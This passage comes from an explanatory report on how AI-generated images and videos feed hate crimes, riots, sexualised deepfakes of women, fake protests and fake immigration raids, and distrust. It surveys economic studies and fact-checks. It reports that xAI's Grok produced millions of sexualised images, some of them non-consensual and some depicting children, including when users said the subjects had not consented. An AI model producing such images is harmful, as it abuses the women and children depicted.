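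His most useful case for comparison is from May 2025, when a man drove a car into the crowd at Liverpool Football Club's victory parade. Users again speculated that the driver was an immigrant or an asylum seeker, and inauthentic accounts, apparently seeking revenue, produced 40% of that speculation. The police said within hours that they had arrested a white British man, and no riots broke out. A single case cannot show that the early statement prevented riots, but it shows that automated rumour is not enough to start one.

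The link is much clearer for harm to particular people. After the attack on Jewish people at Bondi Beach in Australia in December 2025, an AI-generated image appeared to show an injured survivor, Arsen Ostrovsky, smiling as a woman painted fake blood on his face. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues report that the replies included antisemitic abuse and threats against him. Identifiable accounts posted these replies in direct response to the image. Some of those users would no doubt have abused Jews that day without it, but they might not have targeted him.

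The same researchers rated some British fakes as capable of contributing to unrest. One was a picture of a "migrant mob" with axes in a Birmingham hospital. Elon Musk shared it in February 2025, and it had more than 1.7 million views. The rating means that the claim was substantially false, enough people believed it, and those people had the means and a possible motive to act. The researchers say further research is needed to establish whether anyone did.

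### How economists isolate the effect of social media

Hostile posts and hate crimes tend to rise together because both follow events such as a stabbing. To find out whether the posts themselves cause additional hate crimes, economists look for places or weeks in which social media use was higher or lower for reasons unrelated to local hostility.

The best-known study, *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019), covers Germany from January 2015 to February 2017, when about a million refugees arrived and AI images played no part. It uses a list of 3,335 incidents against refugees that two charities compiled. Two thirds were damage to refugee homes, 534 were assaults and 225 were arson. The researchers assigned each incident to one of 4,466 municipalities and one of 111 weeks.

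They then needed two measures of Facebook activity. For the national mood, they counted posts mentioning refugees on the Facebook page of the AfD, which ranged from 2 to 259 a week. For local exposure, they worked out by hand where the page's active users lived. From the averages they publish, they could place about 34,000 of the 93,000. In simplified form, they estimated:

> incidents in a town in a week = the town's usual level + the national level that week + *b* × (refugee posts that week × the town's AfD Facebook users per head)

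*b* was above zero, meaning that a surge of posts about refugees went with a larger rise in incidents in towns with many AfD Facebook users than in towns with few. The pattern was strongest for violent incidents such as arson and assault.

That alone would not show that Facebook mattered, because a town with many AfD supporters might react more strongly to the same news even without the internet. So Müller and Schwarz looked at interruptions in access. Facebook had major technical failures in nine of the 111 weeks, and some towns lost their internet connection at various times. The supporters and the news were the same, but fewer people could see the posts. During both kinds of interruption, the extra incidents in towns with many users disappeared.

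They also tried to rule out other explanations. To measure Facebook use without measuring politics, they replaced AfD users with local followers of the Facebook page for Nutella, the chocolate spread, and found the same pattern. Posts on the AfD page about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link was also weaker in weeks when a football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election drew attention away from refugees.

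The two kinds of interruption do not deserve equal weight. The summary statistics imply that local internet failures affected only about 300 of the 495,726 combinations of town and week. There was one incident for every 149 combinations, so without any effect one would expect:

> 300 ÷ 149 ≈ 2 incidents

A result that depends on whether two incidents happened is fragile, although towns with failures may have been larger than average, in which case more incidents would be expected. The nine weeks of Facebook failures provide much better evidence because they cover the whole country and would normally contain about 270 incidents, but nine weeks is still a small sample. Failures also usually last hours rather than days, so it is surprising that they would cancel the whole effect.

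Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spreads and strengthens existing hostility toward refugees, which has other sources, rather than creating it. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), the version published in an economics journal, keeps the outages as its main test and adds that right-wing social media posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports.

Later studies used other chance events. *From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), by the same two economists, studied the United States using a March 2007 technology festival in Texas where Twitter first became popular. Counties that happened to be home to people who joined then had more Twitter users years later. Where Twitter use was one standard deviation higher, anti-Muslim hate crimes rose by over 30% more after Donald Trump began his first presidential campaign.

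*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) examines VK, Russia's main social network. VK's founder was a student in St Petersburg, and its first users were his fellow students, so the cities they came from adopted it early. Greater use of VK led to more ethnic hate crimes, but only in cities where nationalists already had strong support. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people find one another and plan.

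Germany provided another test in 2017, when it passed a law threatening platforms with fines of up to €50 million for leaving up plainly illegal posts. In *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2022) found that anti-refugee hate crimes then fell in towns with more far-right Facebook users, relative to other towns. A later version of the paper puts the fall at about 1% for each standard deviation of far-right Facebook use. The effect is small, but platforms removed only some of the hostile posts, and the study measured crimes rather than opinions.

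Evidence from online searches is weaker. *Conspiracy to Commit* (Aziani, Lo Giudice and Shadman Yazdi, 2025) tested whether searches for 36 conspiracy theories helped a neural network predict hate crimes in Michigan from 2015 to 2019. Searches for a few, including the great replacement, improved predictions of hate crimes two to three weeks later, but most showed no clear connection. With 36 theories tested, a few could have improved the predictions by chance, and something else may have increased both the searches and the crimes.

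The German, American and Russian studies make it likely that social media adds to violence against minorities where hostility already exists, but they do not show what kind of post is responsible. If social media mainly helps people coordinate, as in Russia, a message giving a time and place matters more than a picture, and AI adds little. If it instead keeps people's attention on refugees for a week, a stream of synthetic videos could add a good deal, unless the videos only replace other posts about refugees.

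### What a study of AI content would need

No comparable study of AI content appears to exist yet. It would need a record of how many hostile AI posts people in each town saw each week, which only the platforms have. It would also need an event that changed the supply of AI posts but not the supply of other hostile posts. A one-day outage of an image generator would be a weak test, because people would still see pictures made earlier or in other countries. It would be much better to study a platform that began hiding hostile AI posts in some regions before others, because the regions still waiting would show what happens without the change.

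Any effect of AI-generated posts on violence may also be too small to detect. Suppose that hostile posts of all kinds account for 10% of attacks, and that AI adds 10% to the hostile posts people see. AI would then account for about 1% of attacks, or 33 of the 3,335 incidents in the German data. A total of that size varies by about 58 (its square root) through chance alone, so a study would need far more incidents, or a much larger change in exposure, to detect the effect.

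Court files may be better evidence about a single riot, which might not show up in an average. Prosecutors charged more than 1,000 people over the 2024 riots, and the phones police examined could show which images defendants saw before they went out and which they only shared afterwards.

The closest attempt so far concerns protests outside hotels that house asylum seekers. The Independent reported in 2025 that, according to a submission to another parliamentary committee, AI images of Muslims with guns or suicide vests were helping to stoke these protests and leading more people to take part. The figures behind this come from Lopes Buarque and Lewis's study of two X accounts, which measured how often X displayed posts, not protest attendance. The posts date from July and August 2024, a year before the largest wave of hotel protests.

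That wave began in Epping, near London, in July 2025, after police charged an asylum seeker living at a local hotel with sexual assault. A court later convicted him. The protests started in response to a real event, though synthetic images may have increased attendance. Nobody seems to have tested this by comparing attendance in towns where many people had seen the images with attendance in similar towns where few had.

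### Discrimination

Discrimination is usually harder to see than violence, because rejected applicants rarely learn why they were turned down. The standard way to detect it is to send out matched applications that differ only in the name. In the best-known example, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. CVs with names common among white Americans received replies 9.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for equivalent CVs with names common among Black Americans.

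To test the effect of synthetic content in this way, researchers would have to find employers who had seen a lot of it and others who had seen little, then compare the gap in reply rates between the two kinds of name in each group. If replies average 8%, a study would need about 23,000 applications for each combination of name type and exposure level, or some 92,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap one percentage point wider among the more exposed employers. Studies of landlords and letting agents would also need very large samples.

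The closest evidence on hiring is the experiment by Alvero and colleagues with AI-generated faces, but it did not test whether some groups of applicants were harmed more than others. The evidence on benefits is even weaker, since nobody has traced a refused claim or a cut in payments to the fake food aid videos.

Hostile online reports from the public could plausibly direct police officers towards migrants. *Hate speech toward migrants on a citizen reporting platform* (Graells-Garrido, Opitz and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 553,000 reports that people in Santiago, Chile, sent in 2024 to an app that both neighbours and the authorities can read. The share of reports that mentioned migrants was 3% overall and 10% among reports of public disorder. Software detected hate speech more often in reports that mentioned migrants, but it made many mistakes in testing. The data do not include what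 the authorities did with the reports, and the study was not about AI-generated content.

The clearest case of AI output being used in an official decision was accidental. In October 2025 the authorities in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa, a decision that critics regarded as discrimination against Jews. The police case for the ban referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable apologised in January 2026 and said the error came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite the episode as an example of AI misinformation with consequences. Nobody had invented the match to stir up hatred, and no recommender system had spread the error. The police had also relied on violence around a Maccabi match in Amsterdam the year before, so they might well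 have supported the ban without the false claim.

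## Sexualised fakes of women

A sexualised fake of a real woman can hurt her even if every viewer knows that it is fake and thinks no worse of women afterwards. The harm begins when she or people she knows see the picture. The invented Maccabi match, by contrast, had consequences only because police officers believed it was real.

Some of the damage depends on whether viewers think the fake is real. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists risks including lost jobs, damaged reputations, psychological harm, bullying and sextortion, which is blackmail with intimate images. An employer may reject a woman because he takes a fake for a real photograph, and a blackmailer only needs her to fear that someone will make that mistake. But even if all her colleagues know that the picture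 is fake, she still has to work with people who have seen it. The regulator also held that a fake counts as personal information about the woman it depicts, however inaccurate it is, because it appears to be about her.

An "AI-generated" label would therefore do little for her, because whether the picture was real was never her main complaint.

### How many people it happens to

The best-known figures come from a survey of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, which Umbach, Henry and colleagues published in 2024 as *Non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery*. In it, 2.2% of respondents said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to such behaviour themselves. Two other surveys asked about more kinds of abuse and found far more victims:

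| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | over 16,000 adults in ten countries | deepfake pornography | 2.2% |
| Flynn and colleagues | 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in Britain, Australia and New Zealand | making, sharing or threatening to share deepfakes or digitally altered images | 14.1% |
| *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* | adults in several countries | taking, making, sharing or threatening to share any intimate image without consent, including real ones | almost a quarter |

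Flynn and colleagues, whose results Sippy and colleagues summarise, ran their survey in 2019, before the present tools existed, yet their figure is six times that of Umbach and colleagues. Their broader wording probably explains most of the gap, since it includes faces pasted onto other bodies with ordinary editing software. In their survey, 11.3% reported that someone had made such an image of them, 10.4% that someone had distributed one, and 10.1% that someone had threatened to. These add up to 31.8%, so the average victim reported more than two of the three. People who make such pictures may usually go on to use them, or victims may seldom hear about the ones that stay private.

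*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) covers much more than AI. The abuse rates it reports were lowest in Europe. Women and men reported abuse about equally often, but women reported greater harm.

Small percentages are sensitive to careless answers. If one respondent in a hundred ticked "yes" by mistake or as a joke, the true share of victims in the ten-country survey would be about 1.2%, little more than half the published figure. The survey probably also missed some victims, because many do not know that fakes of them exist. An article on the website of the Center for the Study of Organized Hate about sexualised AI images of Muslim women describes how a friend sent Samreen Ayoub, a freelance model from Indian-administered Kashmir, a clip that was circulating on Instagram. If the friend had not sent it, she might have answered "no" to a survey.

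Counts of images don't depend on people's memories. Sippy and colleagues cite news reports that people had used apps such as Telegram to generate fake nudes of more than 680,000 women. But such a count covers only the services that someone has looked into, and it can't show what share of women are affected.

### The Grok episode

The largest counts of sexualised fakes cover a few days on X around New Year 2026. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has been able to edit pictures for users through its X account since spring 2025. When users ask for an edit in a public thread, the result appears there for anyone to see. In late December 2025, just after xAI had made editing easier, users began asking Grok to sexualise photographs of women and in some cases of children. On 28 December the account apologised for an image of two young girls.

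On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and demand exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for The New York Times, found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Three groups estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised:

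| Source | Images from | What counted | Share of images | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | men, women or children in sexual positions or in revealing clothing such as swimwear, among other things | 65% | 3 million in eleven days |
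| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | anyone in minimal clothing | 53% | none |

Conger and colleagues had software classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and scaled that up:

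> 12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65%, and 65% of about 4.6 million images ≈ 3 million

With a sample that large, chance could move the share by less than one percentage point, so the difference between 1.8 million and 3 million comes mostly from the definitions. The other estimates are closer than they seem. In AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women. These women appeared in about 43% of all the images, close to the 41% in The New York Times.

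The estimate for children is less precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, which implies a total of about 23,000, but sampling error alone could put the figure anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Vergnolle (2026) writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The total could be lower, and some of the images may fall outside that legal category because the Center's definition of sexualised includes swimwear. The episode is serious even at the bottom of the range, which would mean well over a thousand such images a day.

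None of the three estimates counts non-consensual images separately. The Center did not say how many of its 3 million were non-consensual, according to AFP. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit counts as sexualised, and so does a woman's edited photograph of herself. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations in which Grok generated images and found that about 3% ended in a non-consensual intimate image. The share may have been much higher at the peak, but even 3% of 4.6 million is about 138,000 images. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fakes of real people, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people when it was most popular, according to Conger and colleagues.

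These figures also count images rather than women. Some women may appear in dozens of images and others in only one. In *Sexualized images on X*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem on X goes well beyond Grok and that X blocked the group's research into it.

### What the companies changed

X and xAI told the Canadian regulator that they became aware of the problem on 28 December. Their first technical restrictions came on 8 January, when xAI blocked such requests to Grok's public account and limited its image generation to paying users. The Center's estimate of 3 million images covers the eleven days from 29 December to 8 January.

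The companies told the regulator that they had extended the block to all versions of Grok on 14 January. But Conger and colleagues wrote on 22 January that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still generate sexual content in private. On X, the chatbot now mostly ignored requests for images of people in bikinis but still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

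The Canadian regulator cites AI Forensics' finding that close to 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal clothing by 13 or 14 January, down from more than half. X reported that violations had fallen by about half, but the regulator objected that the original total was unclear. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still sexualised pictures of people when users said explicitly that those people had not consented.

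Removing images after they were posted had limited effect. By 6 March, X had taken down 126 posts with intimate or child abuse images after reports from users in Canada. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still available on X on 15 January, and that people with a direct link could open other images even after X had removed the posts.

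### What regulators and courts have decided

X and xAI argued that users are primarily responsible for what they generate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected this in June 2026, because the companies built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. It found that both had broken privacy law and had launched the feature without properly assessing the risks. It asked them to suspend Grok's image generator until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused and disputed the findings, but accepted the other recommendations, including annual outside audits. The regulator left the complaint unresolved, then called for powers to fine companies and issue binding orders.

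Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that an Amsterdam court went further in March, temporarily prohibiting xAI and Grok from generating or distributing in the Netherlands images that undress people without their explicit permission. Offlimits (2026), the Dutch organisation that brought the case, puts the penalty at €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. It argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice because Grok doesn't check where the person in a picture lives, but Reuters described the order as covering the Netherlands.

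Britain and the European Union opened investigations into X in January and have not concluded them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the British regulator narrowed its case in October to X's duties on illegal content, which includes intimate image abuse. It had not yet issued provisional findings. The European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle noted on 3 December that X had filed three annual risk reports under that law, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. She fears that if Europe cannot enforce its rules here, where much of the content is plainly illegal, it will not be able to enforce them against disinformation.

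### Women in public life

AI Forensics analysed about 20,000 of Grok's images. It found that 6% depicted public figures, and about a third of those showed political figures, which is about 2% of the sample, or roughly 400 images. Not all of these showed women and not all were sexual, but the sexualised images included ones of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, and Kamala Harris, according to Engadget. Most targets were less prominent. Conger and colleagues found influencers, musicians and actresses, but also apparently ordinary users, and *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* also found that the targets were mostly women and not only celebrities.

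Politicians and journalists cannot easily do their work without showing their faces and answering strangers, so women in these jobs are easy targets, and withdrawing from public view harms their work more than it would most people's. In 2018, before today's AI tools, someone spread a pornographic deepfake of Rana Ayyub, an Indian Muslim journalist known for criticising the government. She later wrote that she had censored herself and become much more cautious about what she posted. Her account is good evidence of how the deepfake affected her, but it can't show how common her reaction is.

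The best-known figures on withdrawal cover all online abuse, not only sexualised fakes. *Online violence against women journalists* (Posetti, Aboulez and colleagues, 2020), a survey for UNESCO, received answers from 901 journalists in 125 countries. Of the women, 73% had experienced online violence. Thirty per cent said they had responded by censoring themselves on social media, 20% by withdrawing from all online interaction, and 2% by leaving journalism. Journalists who had suffered abuse were probably more likely to answer, which would inflate the first three percentages. The 2% is probably too low, because women who have left journalism are unlikely to fill in a survey for journalists.

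These are women's accounts of what they did, which are better evidence than predictions of what they would do if someone made a fake of them. Observed behaviour would be better still, and the Grok episode is unusually suitable for studying it because the images appeared in dated public threads. Researchers could compare how often each targeted woman posted in the months before and after. They would need to make the same comparison for similar women who were not targeted, since many people post less on X for other reasons. They would also have to distinguish women who stopped posting from those who only made their accounts private. Even a woman who stops posting may remain in public life, as when a member of parliament leaves X but keeps her seat.

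### Muslim women in India

The Center for the Study of Organized Hate collected pictures in India that are hostile to Muslim women both as women and as Muslims. Some are memes that place Muslim women in religious dress in sexual scenes, and others are fabricated pornography of real journalists and activists. Many pair what the researchers call a "Muslim-coded woman" with a "Hindu-coded man".

Pairing Muslim women with Hindu men reverses the roles in the "Love Jihad" conspiracy theory. In the theory, a Hindu woman is a victim whom her community must protect from Muslim men, while in the pictures a Muslim woman is a prize that Hindu men have taken. Her religious dress is needed to identify her as Muslim, and without it the picture would be ordinary pornography. A single image can therefore degrade the woman, humiliate Muslim men and flatter the Hindu men it is made for.

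The women in headscarves in the memes are invented, so the memes can do harm only by changing what viewers think of Muslim women or by making Muslim women who see them feel less safe. Fabricated pornography of a real Muslim journalist harms her directly, and may also discourage other Muslim women from speaking in public. Experiments on viewers' attitudes would not measure either of these effects.

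Zenith Khan, who worked on the study, said that generative AI turns sexual fantasy into imagery "at speed and at no cost". But the hostility predates the technology. In 2021 and 2022, the makers of two apps, Sulli Deals and Bulli Bai, chose much the same targets without needing AI. They took real photographs of Muslim women, many of them journalists and activists, from social media and pretended to auction them. Today's generators would let such people make pornography of each woman as well, which is a worse injury to her even if it reaches the same men and does not change how they regard her.

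### Whether viewers become more hostile

Sexualised fakes may also make viewers think worse of women in general, but the broadest evidence on this comes from older media. *Media and Sexualization* (Ward, 2016) reviewed 135 studies from the previous two decades. In experiments, men and women who had seen sexualised portrayals thought less of women's competence, morality and humanity. Everyday exposure was associated with more sexist beliefs and greater tolerance of sexual violence, although sexist people may also seek out such material.

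This makes it plausible that AI-generated images affect viewers, since they are sexualised portrayals too. It also suggests that AI may add little to the effect, because pornography and sexualised advertising were already widespread before Grok could edit photographs, and another picture of a woman in a bikini is not new to viewers.

The abuse on X was new in that it took place in public, often in reply to the woman herself. On 5 January, one woman responded to an image of herself with "I didn’t give you my permission". Anyone reading such a thread could see that she objected and that the picture had appeared anyway. The Polish survey by Soral, Liu and Bilewicz linked social media use to a belief that others accept anti-Muslim hate speech, and public threads could likewise lead people to believe that others accept this treatment of women. The outcry that followed could have led them to believe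 the opposite.

Surveys of people who watch deepfake pornography cannot show whether it causes prejudice against women. Sippy and colleagues cite a report by Home Security Heroes, a consumer security website, in which three quarters of viewers said they felt no guilt. The material may have dulled their consciences, or people with scruples may never have watched it. An experiment could do better by comparing reactions to a sexual picture that a woman published herself with reactions to a similar picture that someone else faked, then asking participants about women in general. But researchers could not ethically use a fake made without the woman's consent, so they would have to mislead participants into thinking she had not agreed to it.

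## Fake protests, fake raids and mistrust between groups

People can misjudge a group without disliking it. Someone may wrongly believe that most of their neighbours want immigrants gone, that agents are about to raid a school, or that a real video of an officer's violence is fake. Mistakes like these about how many people hold a view, what they intend or whether they are honest can deepen social division even if prejudice stays the same.

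### Crowds that never gathered

In September 2026, TikTok users in Europe were seeing many AI videos of invented far-right protests against immigration and European governments. Euronews' *Wave of AI videos showing far-right protests in Europe spreads online* (2026) cites experts who think the aim is to "amplify societal polarisation". Some of the German videos carried messages favourable to the AfD, according to Faktenfackel's *KI-Videos erfinden Massenproteste auf TikTok*.

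In Britain that month, Full Fact checked AI images of a protest in Portsmouth about migrants arriving in small boats, and AI videos of a march in London and a protest in Manchester. Its November article *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) describes a video of a street full of people with Union Jacks and St George's crosses. A man in the video complains that the mainstream media won't show the march and adds, "Just look at the size of this crowd". Full Fact found that there had been no march of that size in Britain in the preceding weeks, though there had been large ones in London in September 2025 and May 2026.

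A fake protest video set in Gosport, a town on England's south coast, was closer to the truth. A Facebook account called UK Today posted it on 8 November 2026, and it showed a crowd chanting "Deport". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that a Tesco shop in the video had a second sign reading "Teso" and that a phone vanished from a protester's hand. The caption disclosed that the video was AI-made and did not show a real protest, but only at the end, after a headline about hundreds gathering and a question inviting comments. Hundreds of people had marched against immigration in Gosport two weeks earlier. A viewer who missed the disclaimer would have been wrong about the date and the footage, but roughly right about how many local people had protested.

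People also make movements look bigger by altering footage of real crowds, without generating crowds with AI. Before the German election of February 2025, TikTok accounts posted videos of large demonstrations in which marchers seemed to chant "East, East, East Germany" in support of the AfD. Correctiv's *Wrong soundtrack* (2025) traced the footage to marches against right-wing extremism in January 2024, where the crowd had shouted that all of Berlin hated the AfD. Somebody had replaced the sound, and some of the videos had millions of views.

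AI makes it easy to produce fake protest videos in bulk. Maldita.es' *TikTok polarization industry* (2026), an investigation by a Spanish fact-checking organisation, found 550 TikTok accounts that had posted more than 5,800 AI videos of protests, set in 18 countries. The videos had over 89 million views in total, an average of about 15,000 each, although a few reached four million. The person behind several of the accounts said they wanted to gain followers and then earn money from TikTok or sell the accounts. One account supported both candidates in Chile's 2025 presidential election within hours. Because such operators follow the news rather than a cause, people on each side of a dispute may see fake videos of large crowds supporting the other.

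### What a crowd suggests about everyone else

A march is weak evidence of what other people think. Someone who is quietly hostile to immigrants may watch an anti-immigrant march and conclude that many others agree. They may then become more willing to voice their hostility, even if their attitude has not changed.

Economists have tested this with information instead of pictures. Shortly before the 2016 American election, Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin asked people in strongly Republican states whether the researchers should give a dollar to an anti-immigration organisation, at no cost to the participant. *From Extreme to Mainstream* reports that about 54% agreed when they expected the decision to stay private, but only about 34% when they thought a researcher might contact them about it. The gap disappeared among participants who first read that Donald Trump was certain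 to win their state, because more of them agreed when they thought they might be contacted. The news did not make them more willing to donate in private.

This result does not transfer easily to fake marches. Participants learned from a forecast that most voters in their state backed Trump, whereas a march shows only the people who turned up. Gosport has about 82,000 inhabitants, so even 800 marchers would be about 1% of residents and would reveal little about the views of the rest. Many viewers overlook this, and clips from several cities could suggest a national mood that no single clip could. But nobody appears to have shown people synthetic crowds and then measured what they believed about public opinion or were willing to say.

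AI-generated calls to protest can attract many views without bringing people onto the streets. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes a network of at least 25 accounts that posted AI-generated videos of angry crowds and called for protests on 25 March 2026. A newer account, mostly in Russian, made the same call and gained more than 140,000 views in a week. No protest took place on 25 March. Moldova's police had warned that the campaign might be an attempt at destabilisation, which may have deterred some people.

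Fake crowds also reach people who disagree with the marchers, and may convince them that the country is more hostile than it is. Many people already misjudge their opponents. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that Democrats imagined Republicans to be more extreme than they were. *Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information* reports that, in Brazil around the 2022 election, telling participants where a group really stood on a single controversial policy reduced affective polarisation. The largest reduction was 6.66 points on a scale of liking. The study corrected false beliefs rather than creating them, but if exaggerated ideas of the other side increase dislike, a fake crowd chanting "Deport" could plausibly increase it too.

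### Invented immigration raids

Immigrants and their families in the United States also see synthetic videos, many of them about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that might deport them. Invented encounters with ICE agents circulate alongside footage of real ones. palabra's *Is It Real?* (2026), published by an association of Hispanic journalists, describes a synthetic clip with more than 8.5 million views in which a New York policewoman confronts an ICE agent and rips off his mask. In another, with nearly 6 million views, a Mexican woman hits an agent. An account called Mike Wayne has posted thousands of such videos on Facebook and Instagram.

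palabra says that AI videos increasingly target Latino communities, and blames weaker moderation in Spanish and heavy reliance on unverified online sources. The view counts do not show how many of the viewers were Latino, or how many took the videos for real. Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most of the confrontations probably came from accounts seeking clicks. He thought some opponents of ICE might be watching them as "fan fiction", but that most viewers couldn't tell they were fake.

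Other clips are more likely to frighten people. HuffPost described one in which ICE agents line up Latino workers at a Walmart and put them into a van marked "IMMIGRATION AND CERS". On 1 November 2026 a TikTok account posted a video in Spanish that supposedly showed ICE taking immigrant children from Northdale Middle School in Minnesota. The school district told Lead Stories that nothing of the kind had happened there (*Video FALSO de ICE Llevándose a Niños de Escuela en Minnesota*, 2026). Lead Stories found an English version from January, which the detection tool Hive rated 99.9% likely to be AI-made. Hive returned no result for the Spanish copy, perhaps because someone had added graphics to it. A fake can therefore reappear in another language more than nine months later, in a form that is harder to check with software.

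A parent who believes the Northdale video might keep a child at home for no reason. Videos that give false reassurance could be more dangerous. Someone who has watched police officers arrest ICE agents, in videos that DW's *Fact check* (2026) identified as fake, may expect the local police to step in during a real raid. Someone who has seen a woman hit an agent without consequences in a video may underestimate the risk of doing the same, even though assaulting a federal officer is a serious crime.

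Both effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured either. They would be hard to separate from the effect of real raids, which give people good reason to be afraid. The economist Thomas Dee found that pupils' absences rose by 22% in five school districts in California's Central Valley after immigration raids there in January 2025. A similar study of a fake could compare attendance at Northdale in the days after the video spread with attendance at comparable schools nearby. This would work only if people in the area had seen the fake and there were no real raids that week.

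The same video can also mean opposite things to different groups. An opponent of ICE may enjoy seeing a Mexican woman hit an agent, while a supporter may take it as proof that Mexicans attack the police. The creator earns money from both viewers. Viewers can react in either way without having met anyone from the other group, and each group holds an event that never happened against the other.

### Dismissing real recordings as fake

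Fakes can also damage trust by making it easier for guilty people to dismiss genuine recordings. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this advantage, according to an article for the American think tank Brookings by political scientists who later tested the idea.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults for *The Liar's Dividend* (2025). Participants read or watched a report of a real scandal involving a politician, and some groups then saw an invented response from the politician. In it, the politician either said that nobody can tell what is true any more, which creates uncertainty, or accused opponents of making the story up, which rallies supporters. Both responses raised support for the politician among voters of different parties, and both worked better than silence or an apology.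 In a further experiment, a fact-check removed the benefit.

The liar's dividend was clear when the scandal was reported in text, but mostly absent when there was a video. The false denials also did not lower trust in the media in general. But the experiments predate the video generators that became widely available in 2025, and people may now be more willing to doubt footage. One reason to expect this is Clark and Lewandowsky's finding that a general warning about deepfakes weakened the effect of a real video. Repeating the experiments with the same scandals would show whether false denials still mostly fail when there is a video.

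Events in Minneapolis in January 2026 suggest that video can still settle a dispute. Federal immigration agents killed two American citizens there, Renee Good and Alex Pretti. Officials said that Good had tried to run over an officer and that Pretti had drawn a gun, but bystanders' footage contradicted both claims, according to DW. AI-generated clips were spreading at the same time, and Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, a research group, warned that they could undermine trust in video evidence. DW's account suggests that this did not happen in these cases. Several people had filmed the killings, which made the footage harder to dismiss than a single clip would have been.

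Members of minorities who are attacked often have less evidence than that, and may have only one clip or their own word. People can also use AI to fabricate evidence that a real victim is lying, as with the fake picture of Arsen Ostrovsky after the Bondi Beach attack. Politicians have supporters who want to believe them, so experiments on political scandals may not predict how people judge a stranger from another community.

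People can trust a sender less merely because they suspect it of using AI-generated images. Bünzli and Eppler (2026), in *Realistic AI-generated climate disaster images decrease support for climate action*, ran three experiments with 2,580 people. Highly realistic disaster images caused stronger emotions but lowered trust in the organisation using them, especially if viewers suspected or knew that the images were synthetic. Unlabelled images that viewers suspected were synthetic also made them less willing to make personal sacrifices. Campaigners might face the same reaction if they illustrate the real suffering of refugees with invented scenes, although the experiments did not test this.

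### Cynicism and polarisation

There is some evidence that synthetic content makes people more suspicious of institutions. In *False failures, real distrust*, researchers randomly assigned people in the United States and Singapore to watch a deepfake about an infrastructure failure or to be in a control group. Among the 303 American participants, average distrust of government was 3.48 in the deepfake group and 3.19 in the control group, a difference that was barely statistically significant (*d* = 0.24, *p* = 0.04). The deepfake made no difference among the 310 participants in Singapore. Because assignment was random, the American result is evidence that the deepfake increased distrust, but it concerns distrust of the government, not of other citizens, and one more study could easily overturn it.

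A survey linking AI disinformation to political cynicism cannot show that one caused the other. *Effects of AI Disinformation Content Exposure on Political Cynicism* (Bruns, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues surveyed about 1,200 Americans before the 2024 election. Those who said they had seen more AI disinformation thought it was more widespread, and those who thought it was widespread were more cynical. Cynicism was also associated with refusing to accept the election result. But a cynical person may be quicker to decide that a strange video is AI disinformation, and so report having seen more of it. The survey also relied on people's own reports of exposure, which are unreliable.

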